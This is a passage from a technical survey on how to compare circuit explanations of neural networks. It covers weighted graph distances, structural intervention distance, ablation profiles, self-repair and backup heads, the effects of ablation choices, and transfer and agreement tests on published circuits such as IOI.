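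This is weaker evidence for keeping names in the graphs than it looks, because a classifier given only surface features of the prompts also scored 100%. It could do so because the two kinds of corruption repeated the names in the prompts a different number of times. When Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri balanced those counts, the surface classifier fell to 55%, while named edges and the name-blind summary both scored 100%. The raw patching effects scored 100% in both tests, so building graphs from them did not improve accuracy.

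Comparisons between models can also fail because the units are too fine. Sheng and Fu scored individual weights in their ordinary and sparse proof-predicting networks and took the ten highest-scoring in each. The two lists shared no weights on any of nine tasks. Removing the top weights did more damage than removing control weights in 16 of 18 conditions, so the lists weren't just noise. But random draws also had an average overlap of zero, so the maximum distance between the lists is not evidence about whether the networks worked alike.

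### Weighted distances and attribution graphs

Full graph edit distance, which searches over node matchings, is still rare in circuit research. Hanna and colleagues suggested a weighted version. In its simplest form, node names are fixed, a missing edge has a score of zero, and changing an edge's score from a to b adds |a − b| to the distance, so the total distance is the sum of |a_e − b_e| over all edges e.

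Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a version of this in *Reforming the Mechanism*, where they try to correct a language model's faulty reasoning patterns, such as inferring "not A" from "A implies B" and "not A implies C", without disturbing the patterns it already gets right. They hypothesise that editing one pattern also affects another when the two have similar circuits. They used edge attribution patching to find a circuit for each pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and computed three distances between circuits, which they call Jaccard, edit and optimal-transport distance.

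The first two turn out to be the same measure. Their edit distance is

Σ |a_e − b_e| / Σ max(a_e, b_e).

The absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, so this distance equals 1 − Σ min(a_e, b_e) / Σ max(a_e, b_e), or one minus the weighted Jaccard overlap. Lei and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a negligible difference. The calculation doesn't match nodes, and agreement between the two distances isn't independent evidence.

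Optimal transport rescales each circuit's edge scores to sum to 1, then finds the smallest average distance that one circuit's weight must move to match the other's. The distance between two edges can depend on their layer, head, component type and token position. In the two-path example, each circuit has half its weight on each of its edges, so if each P edge is a distance c from the corresponding Q edge, the distance between A and B is c. This works like a renaming penalty that grows with the distance between P and Q in the network. Nearby parts may not do similar jobs, however, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

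Lei and colleagues measured interference by fine-tuning the model on one pattern and recording how much its accuracy on another changed, in either direction. Interference was greater between patterns whose circuits were closer, under all three distances. They call this a law and describe interference as proportional to overlap, but they found a negative correlation between distance and interference, which is a weaker result.

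In a better test, they changed the distances by training the model, before editing, to make circuits for the same pattern more alike and circuits for different patterns less alike. On the easiest problems, accuracy on other examples of the edited pattern rose from 63.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.1%, and accuracy on patterns the edit should not have affected rose from 84.9% to 94.3%. The training also included two safeguards for existing abilities. Removing either one eliminated about half of the second gain, so the change in circuit distance can't account for all of the improvement.

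Weighted distances can fail when a network has redundant paths. In the two-path example, if both researchers score edges only on prompts where x is 1, each path compensates for the loss of the other. Every edge then scores zero, so the weighted distance between any two circuits is also zero. Scores also need a common scale, since one team might measure effects in logits and another in probabilities.

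Other recent comparisons use attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt through learned features. The features come from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks using units that are mostly inactive. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) changed one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs before and after. Both versions of the model used the same transcoder, so the features were the same in both graphs and did not have to be matched.

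Counting changed nodes was nearly useless because it made changing one fact look as if it had rebuilt most of the circuit. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as newly appeared, and 27.2% of those in the original graph counted as having disappeared. Friedman and Song then set a noise floor by measuring how much features moved on prompts about facts that the edit should not have affected. When they kept only changes larger than 99% of those movements, the shares fell to 14.0% and 3.2%.

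The fixed transcoder fitted the edited model less well, so some of the apparent change in the circuit may be a failure of the transcoder. A score for how fully its features replace the model's own computation fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompts but barely changed on prompts about other facts. Changes in edges were also poor indicators of which features mattered. When Friedman and Song ranked features by these changes alone, patching the top ones moved the model's answer no more than patching random ones.

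*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds a single graph of the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason, instead of comparing two graphs. The learned features represent only what the training changed, and they interact through the base model's computation. This method suits a pair of related models but doesn't provide a way to compare two researchers' explanations of the same model.

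### Wrong edges and wrong predictions

Causal discovery, the field that infers cause-and-effect graphs from data, has a longer history of scoring one graph against another. Its standard measure is structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of pairs of nodes whose connection differs between the graphs. A missing, extra or reversed edge counts as one difference.

Two estimated graphs can have the same structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the true graph but differ greatly in what they imply about interventions. Peters and Bühlmann (2013) give a five-variable example in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*. In the true graph, X₁ causes X₂, and both cause each of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One estimate adds an edge from Y₁ to Y₂, and the other reverses the edge between X₁ and X₂. Both are otherwise correct, so each has an SHD of 1.

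A researcher who can't run experiments can use a causal graph to decide which variables to hold constant when estimating the effect of another. The simplest method, parent adjustment, compares cases in which that variable differs but its direct causes, or parents, are the same. If the supposed effect is itself one of the parents, the estimated effect is zero.

In a numerical version of the example, X₁ has variance 1, X₂ equals X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, and each Y equals X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The table shows the average effect of raising one variable by 1.

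| Intervention and outcome | True effect | Prediction from the reversed-edge graph |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ on X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ on X₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₁ on each Y | 2 | 1 |
| X₂ on each Y | 1 | 1.5 |

In the reversed graph X₂ has no parents, so the researcher doesn't hold X₁ constant and attributes part of X₁'s effect to X₂. X₁ now has X₂ as a parent, so the researcher holds X₂ constant, which removes the part of X₁'s effect that passes through X₂. With three Y variables, the table contains eight wrong predictions.

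The graph with the extra edge leads to no wrong estimates of effects. The researcher holds Y₁ constant unnecessarily when estimating the effects of Y₂, but Y₁ carries no further information about Y₂ once X₁ and X₂ are fixed.

Peters and Bühlmann turn this count into the structural intervention distance (SID). For a true graph G and an estimate H, SID(G, H) is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which adjusting for the parents of i in H can give the wrong distribution of j after an intervention on i. It is 0 for the extra edge and 8 for the reversed one. With five variables, a single wrong edge can cause at most 8 errors.

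SID isn't symmetric, and it equals zero exactly when H contains every edge of G, even if H also has extra edges. For example, if the true graph G is empty and the estimate H connects every pair of variables, the SHD is as large as possible but the SID is 0.

Parent adjustment is only one way to use a causal graph, and it is statistically inefficient. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) defines a distance for which the user chooses the rule for deriving adjustment formulas from a graph. The distance is the number of formulas derived from the estimated graph that are wrong in the true graph. Parent adjustment gives SID. Adjusting for all of a variable's ancestors gives low distances to graphs that put the variables in a similar causal order. The paper's algorithms are also faster. For SID, computing time grows with the square of the number of nodes in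 sparse graphs and the cube in dense ones, compared with roughly the fourth power before.

A large error and a small one can score the same under all these distances. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant and Jensen, 2016) gives an example in which V₃ equals V₁ plus a tenth of V₂ plus noise. Leaving out either cause gives an SHD and an SID of 1 each. Garant and Jensen then set the omitted cause to 2 and compared the predicted distribution of V₃ with the true one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The error was 0.68 for leaving out V₁ and 0.08 for leaving out V₂.

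Even in causal discovery, most researchers don't check predictions this directly. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 91 papers that reported an evaluation. Of these, 55% scored graph structure and 14% scored predictions about interventions.

### Causal distances applied to circuits

SHD can be applied directly to computational graphs, but it only counts the edges that appear in one graph and not the other. Edges always run from earlier parts of the computation to later ones, so there are no reversed edges for it to detect. SID is poorly suited to these graphs, as the two-path example shows. If we treat A as the true graph and B as the estimate, the SID is 3, with one error each for the effect of P on x, of the output on x and of the output on P. Nobody would make these errors about a neural network,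 because later nodes can't affect earlier ones.

SID counts the effect of P on the output as correct, even though A and B disagree about it. P has no parents in B, so the researcher would hold nothing constant, which would give the right answer if A were true. Parent adjustment doesn't use the fact that B has no path from P to the output. Henckel and colleagues let the user count only chosen pairs, but if we count only effects on the output, as we might want to for circuits, the distance between A and B is 0.

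The full network contains every edge of every circuit, so it would always get a perfect score and SID could never rank a smaller explanation above it. Adjustment also relies on natural variation that a network doesn't have. Once we hold x constant, P has only one possible value, so passive observation can't show what a different value would do. Interpretability researchers don't need adjustment anyway, because they can overwrite P and measure the result.

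Counting wrong predictions is still useful if we replace adjustment with a rule suited to circuits. One simple rule is to predict that a node affects the output if and only if the circuit has a path between them. A and B then agree about x and disagree about P and Q, which summarizes their dispute fairly. This rule ignores the size of effects, so it has the weakness that Garant and Jensen identified.

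Edge weights can only partly fix this, because the importance of an edge depends on which other edges are present. If we delete x → P from explanation A and replace the missing input with zero, the output is always 0 and matches the full network only half the time. If we delete the same edge from the both-path circuit, Q still carries x and the output is always right. Both deletions remove the same edge, so any fixed table of edge weights would give them the same weight.

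## Agreement in the effects of ablation

We can also compare two explanations by the damage each predicts when parts of the network stop working. An ablation profile lists the effect on a behaviour of ablating each part in turn. If m is the model's score with nothing ablated and mᵢ is its score with part i ablated, the profile is the list of differences

Δᵢ = m − mᵢ.

Researchers can measure a circuit's predicted profile of ablation effects by keeping everything outside the circuit ablated while they ablate its parts one at a time. Parts outside the circuit have a predicted effect of zero.

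### Comparing two profiles

Researchers can compare profiles by ordinary correlation, by rank correlation (which uses only the order of the effects), or by the Jaccard overlap of the parts whose removal matters. These measures can give quite different results. Suppose one explanation predicts that removing each of four heads will reduce the output by 10, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 logits respectively, and another predicts 10, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is 0.999 because the first head dominates. The rank correlation is only 0.2 because it gives the three nearly irrelevant heads as much weight as the first. The Jaccard overlap is 1 if only reductions of more than one logit count as mattering. Neither correlation is sensitive to scale, so an explanation that predicts effects ten times too small can still score 1, and it makes sense to report the average size of the errors as well.

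It is easy to confuse three different comparisons here. Setting A's predicted profile against B's measures whether the explanations agree. Setting a predicted profile against the one measured in the model tests accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion does this with sets of parts. Removing the whole of circuit A from the model, then the whole of B, and comparing the damage tests how much the model depends on each circuit. (Transfer tests, which run a circuit on another condition's inputs, are different again.)

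In the two-path example, the three comparisons give three different verdicts. The table shows accuracy after zeroing.

| Zeroed | A predicts | B predicts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Q | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| P and Q | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A's and B's predictions for the two single ablations have a correlation of −1. Neither has a defined correlation with the model, because the model's result is the same under both ablations. Each explanation is right about one ablation and wrong by 50 points about the other. But removing either circuit alone leaves the model at 100%, so the two agree perfectly on whole-circuit removal. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that neither circuit does anything.

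Whole-circuit removal is hard to interpret in real models too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits, two built into transformers by hand and four found in trained ones. The researchers removed each circuit and checked whether the remaining network's score on a prompt still depended on the full model's score. It did for the IOI circuit, the Greater-Than circuit and one that completes Python documentation, so those circuits left out something relevant.

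For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Presumably, replacing everything gives the model's normal answer to the altered prompt, while replacing only a part mixes two incompatible computations. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish the circuit's quality.

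### Why single ablations miss redundancy

Only the last row of the table reveals that the model has two paths. The usual measure of this is the interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

I(P, Q) = Δ_PQ − Δ_P − Δ_Q = 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points.

When we include the joint ablation in the profiles, each explanation has a correlation of 0.5 with the model, and the correlation between A and B rises to −0.5. This is a fairer summary, since each explanation is half right.

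There are too many joint ablations to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Researchers have to choose which ones to test, and they can miss a problem as a result. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of their IOI circuit, or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model responded similarly. Only their targeted search revealed that the circuit was incomplete.

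It takes less compute to work in the other direction, starting from a corrupted run and restoring parts one at a time. In their work on circuit completeness, Chen and colleagues divide connections into OR gates, where any one input is enough, AND gates, where every input is necessary, and ADDER gates, where contributions add up. They prove that ablation fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, and that restoration fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. In the two-path example, if the corrupted input is 0, setting either P or Q to 1 restores the right output, so both paths show up without a joint test. If the corrupted input is 1 and the right answer is 0, we have to restore both. The same max operation is an OR gate for ones and an AND gate for zeros, so it's safest to test in both directions.

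### Backups in real models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways as a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family completed factual statements. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when we ablate the layer. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also disrupts whatever later layers build on the missing output.

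This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup name movers came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

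Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the amount the logit actually falls when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

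Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Before producing logits, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

Self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one, seems to be a minor problem if the aim is to list the main parts of a circuit. A few parts matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so the important parts should still stand out. Self-repair is a bigger problem for comparing profiles of ablation effects, because the network compensates for some heads more than others, which distorts both the sizes and the order of the effects.

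Ablating one part at a time can also miss a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part if we know only its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it in the intact model. They tell the two apart by removing the main parts first and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining part grows. In the two-path example, zeroing Q has no effect while P works but causes a 50-point drop once P is removed. Zeroing an irrelevant node has no effect in either case.

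On IOI, removing the three name movers reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times the damage predicted from their separate effects. Gong and colleagues' score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the figure fell to 40%. This is good evidence that the method detects backups for the name movers specifically.

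The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The score correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to specify the main parts in advance, and two researchers with competing explanations may specify different ones.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation reflects a connection that is always there, rather than a "backup" that switches on only after an ablation. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried roughly half of the effect on the answer. They varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), instead of deleting it. At each strength, they measured how much other, mostly later, units contributed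 to the correct answer.

A unit that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and then more. What they found was close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral point and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. When γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Seven of the ten IOI heads that they could test in GPT-2 small also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

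The two-path example has the same form. When x is 1 and P is set to a value p between 0 and 1, Q's contribution is the output with Q working minus the output with Q at zero, or max(p, 1) − max(p, 0) = 1 − p. This is zero when P is intact and rises steadily as P weakens, although Q's own activation never changes. Unlike Q, the real backup heads do change their outputs. A part can therefore look dormant in the intact model and still follow Ahmad and colleagues' line, so their results don't necessarily conflict with Gong and colleagues'. Most of the evidence for the line comes from one true-or-false task and from units selected because their outputs favour or suppress words related to truth, so the line may not describe self-repair in general.

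### How the method of ablation changes the verdict

The value that replaces an activation can determine whether a network looks redundant. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two-path network loses under three replacements.

| Replacement | P alone | Q alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Value from a random input | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
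| One | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

When the paths are ablated with zeros, they look like perfect substitutes. With random values, they look like independent contributors whose effects add up, and with ones, each looks indispensable. The network is the same in all three rows, so two researchers can measure different profiles without either making a mistake.

Miller and colleagues surveyed how such choices affect tests of circuits. They list six:

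- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activation
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% in the original study. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. When they ablated edges and used the circuit's specified token positions, which is arguably the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear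 only for nodes. Under mean ablation, the score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the average.

The score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Scores on some individual prompts were tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

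Miller and colleagues give a case where the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves that information intact and the edge isn't needed. Zeroing destroys the information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Earlier tests had run three search methods with resampling but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When scored against the resampling circuit, all three were perfect, though two had been adapted to work on edges.

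Resampling is also not always a neutral way to remove information. In another test, a model had to choose which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33%, the rate for guessing. Resampling left it at 0%, because the new values came from an athlete in a different sport and supplied a wrong answer. A 50-point effect therefore means something different under resampling, where the floor is 0%, than under mean ablation, where it is roughly 33%.

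Ahmad and colleagues place all these replacements on their scale of signal strength. If a neuron takes the value a on a prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, replacing its activation with v gives a strength of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. For example, suppose that a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about the answer. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, it gives λ = 2, which *doubles* the signal that was supposed to disappear. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average, but not for every pair of prompts. If two researchers zero the same neuron on different prompts, they may be running something close to opposite experiments.

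### Every subset of twelve neurons

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups in four small language models. One experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons largely by how much zeroing them reduced the answer margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong one's), then tried replacing the same neurons' activations with other values.

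| Neurons | Replacement | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Zero | 27% |
| Selected | Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Selected | Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Selected | Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Random | Zero | 0% |

Zeroing and resampling disagree completely because the neurons' activations are almost constant. Their median magnitude was 2.53, but they typically differed by only 0.12 from their averages on other questions. Resampling therefore changes almost nothing, while zeroing removes a constant that the rest of the network depends on. There is no sign that the model uses these neurons to tell one capital question from another, so they explain little about why it answers "Paris".

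The usual checks would not have revealed this. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the profile over all subsets had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 with the profile on rephrased questions. That last figure is also less impressive than it looks. When effects add up, the 12 single effects determine the whole profile, and the ordinary correlation over all subsets is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²),

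where aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's effects in the two profiles. If all the effects are positive, this is well above zero even for unrelated profiles. For effects drawn at random between 0 and 1, it averages about 0.75. A correlation of 0.96 still indicates real agreement, but the sensible baseline isn't zero.

A second experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values on the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. (Interchange interventions use the same operation to test a proposed algorithm.)

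The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, and 17 of the 28 cases had two flipping subsets with no neurons in common. In those 17 cases, two researchers could have published subsets with zero overlap, and each could have shown that their neurons were enough to change the answer.

Separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without the redundancy in the two-path example. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by one logit and ablating any one of 12 neurons reduces that lead by 0.3. Ablating any four will flip the answer, so three separate groups of four can each do it, although no neuron backs up any other. Yavuz's measurements mostly fit this simpler explanation. The rescaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed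 a clear interaction. Separate flipping subsets were also more common when the model's lead was small. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below four logits and in 4 of 13 with a larger one, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Much of the apparent conflict between two such subsets would disappear if the researchers reported changes in logits, since both would find that all the neurons contribute.

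The small number of interactions is weak evidence that real backups are rare. Yavuz selected neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects. This could easily miss both P and Q, because zeroing either one alone has no effect.

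## Whether circuits with little overlap are different mechanisms

Two circuits can share almost no edges and still both perform a task perfectly. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit picks the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But a model with one mechanism could produce much the same result if many different subsets of edges could reproduce its answers.

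### A search for low overlap

Chen and colleagues were looking for circuits that differed. They started from DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge e a trainable score l_e. The logistic function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores until a small set of edges does the task alone and the remaining edges fail at it. Once one run had produced a circuit R, they ran the search again with an extra penalty,

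L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R,

which rises whenever the new search keeps an edge of the old circuit. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%. The 4.1% figure is therefore closer to a lower limit than to what two independent teams should expect.

Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, not 96. The pair has twice the chance number in common even though the search was penalising it. (The node overlap of 64.2% tells us less than it seems to. Each circuit touches around 70% of the nodes, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%.)

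Circuits can overlap so little partly because the task requires little of them. With Edge Pruning, another gradient-based method, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the search rewarded only a preference for the right name, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Across 20 penalised runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. I think this suggests a common core, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues take it as evidence against one. A circuit of only those 11 edges also gets more than 90% of prompts right, and one of only three of them gets 86.7%. These three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 of layer 10 to the output.

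When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, barely better than guessing. When they excluded the edges from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found good circuits without these edges only when they split the task into its two templates. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one template and the second in the other. This is weak evidence that the model can do the task without the core, since a circuit could succeed on either template by always copying the name in one position, without detecting which name repeats.

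The three-edge circuit also gives a reason to interpret accuracy under zero ablation with caution. In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues classed head 7 of layer 10 among the heads that make the correct answer *less* likely. In the three-edge circuit, this head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly and suppresses each name according to how often it occurs. That would suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", the correct answer. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that normally makes that answer less likely, and its accuracy shows only what these edges can do in isolation.

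Removing one circuit gives further evidence that the two are not independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. In the two-path example, zeroing the path through P leaves the path through Q working perfectly. The IOI pair behaves differently, either because both circuits depend on the 96 shared edges or because the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

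Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should exist. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to each output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A network with E edges has C(E, s) circuits of size s. If no contribution exceeds B, and outputs closer than δ count as equal, the number of distinguishable results is at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D,

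where D is the number of output values measured. When circuits outnumber results, two of them must give nearly the same outputs, and with a large enough surplus, two of those must have little overlap.

The argument guarantees less than the experiments suggest. It counts one edge per head or MLP block, or 156 edges in GPT-2 small. Even if δ is as large as B, the circuits outnumber the results only when D is about 20 or less, as with the logit difference on 20 prompts. The counting also shows only that the two circuits match each other, while the proof assumes that they match the full model.

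### Transfer tests with one fixed method

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits extracted from rare words transfer to common words, and vice versa. If the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of word, a circuit found on one kind should fail on the other.

In the copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band in the model's training data. A fifth, control condition mixes the four bands in natural proportions. The researchers used three fresh sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The strict core in the table is the set of edges found in all five conditions.

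| Model | Edge overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Accuracy of strict core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.76 | 41.7% | 39.4% | 29.5% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.56 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 61.8% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.43 | 96.4% | 94.8% | 51.4% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.47 | 93.1% | 90.2% | 41.7% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.37 | 87.9% | 85.6% | 12.4% | 97% |

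Transfer efficiency measures how much a circuit's additional edges help on other conditions. It is the average gain in accuracy on those conditions from adding the edges to the strict core, divided by the gain on the circuit's own condition. A score of 1 means the edges help as much on the other conditions, on average, as on the circuit's own, and a score near 0 means they help only on the condition where the search found them.

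The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they seem to include edges shared by two, three or four conditions. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, which is what we would see if the researchers had added back all of the circuit's remaining edges. The efficiency scores are therefore good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but not that edges specific to rare words help with common ones.

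The shared-core result shows that much of the structural disagreement is in edges a circuit can lose with almost no drop in accuracy, which is why circuits with such different edges do equally well. In every model above 70M parameters, keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. In the 1.4B model, this also raises the overlap between bands from 0.37 to 0.66.

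The averages obscure a large exception in the 1.4B model, where circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, compared with an average of about 83% for those bands' own circuits. Circuits from rare words showed no similar drop on common words. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rare-word circuits have more edges. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement fits that explanation, as rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%.

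Circuits also keep a small advantage on their own condition, 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the copying task. The paper treats this as a side effect of resampling because it vanishes under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the circuits of the three largest models to almost no accuracy, leaving little room for an advantage. Under mean ablation, transfer efficiency ranged from 66% to 96%.

To check that the test can detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query and copy what followed it. After another, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, while ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

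On those six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and a transfer efficiency of −0.06, so the extra edges for one rule were useless for the other. This control is valuable but easy, because the two rules depend on different kinds of component, whereas competing mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their parts.

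Transfer results also depend on which edges the evaluation leaves intact. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a node if the circuit includes at least one of them. This raised the strict core's accuracy from 12% to about 97% in the 1.4B model, and by 22 points in the 70M model. Under such a lenient rule, an incomplete circuit can seem to work on almost any input, so a transfer test is much less useful for distinguishing mechanisms.

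### Agreement beyond chance

Two circuits can be equally accurate and still fail on different prompts. Cohen's kappa measures whether their successes and failures coincide more often than their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. For circuits with accuracies a and b,

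p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If each circuit is right 95% of the time, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then 0 if the circuits agree 90.5% of the time, 0.47 if they agree 95% of the time, and 1 if they always agree.

Mahale used kappa to argue that circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable. Mahale varied the search objective, the ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold rule. Just over half of the remaining 7,561 used the same one of the four evaluation metrics, so they are far from an even sample of the settings.

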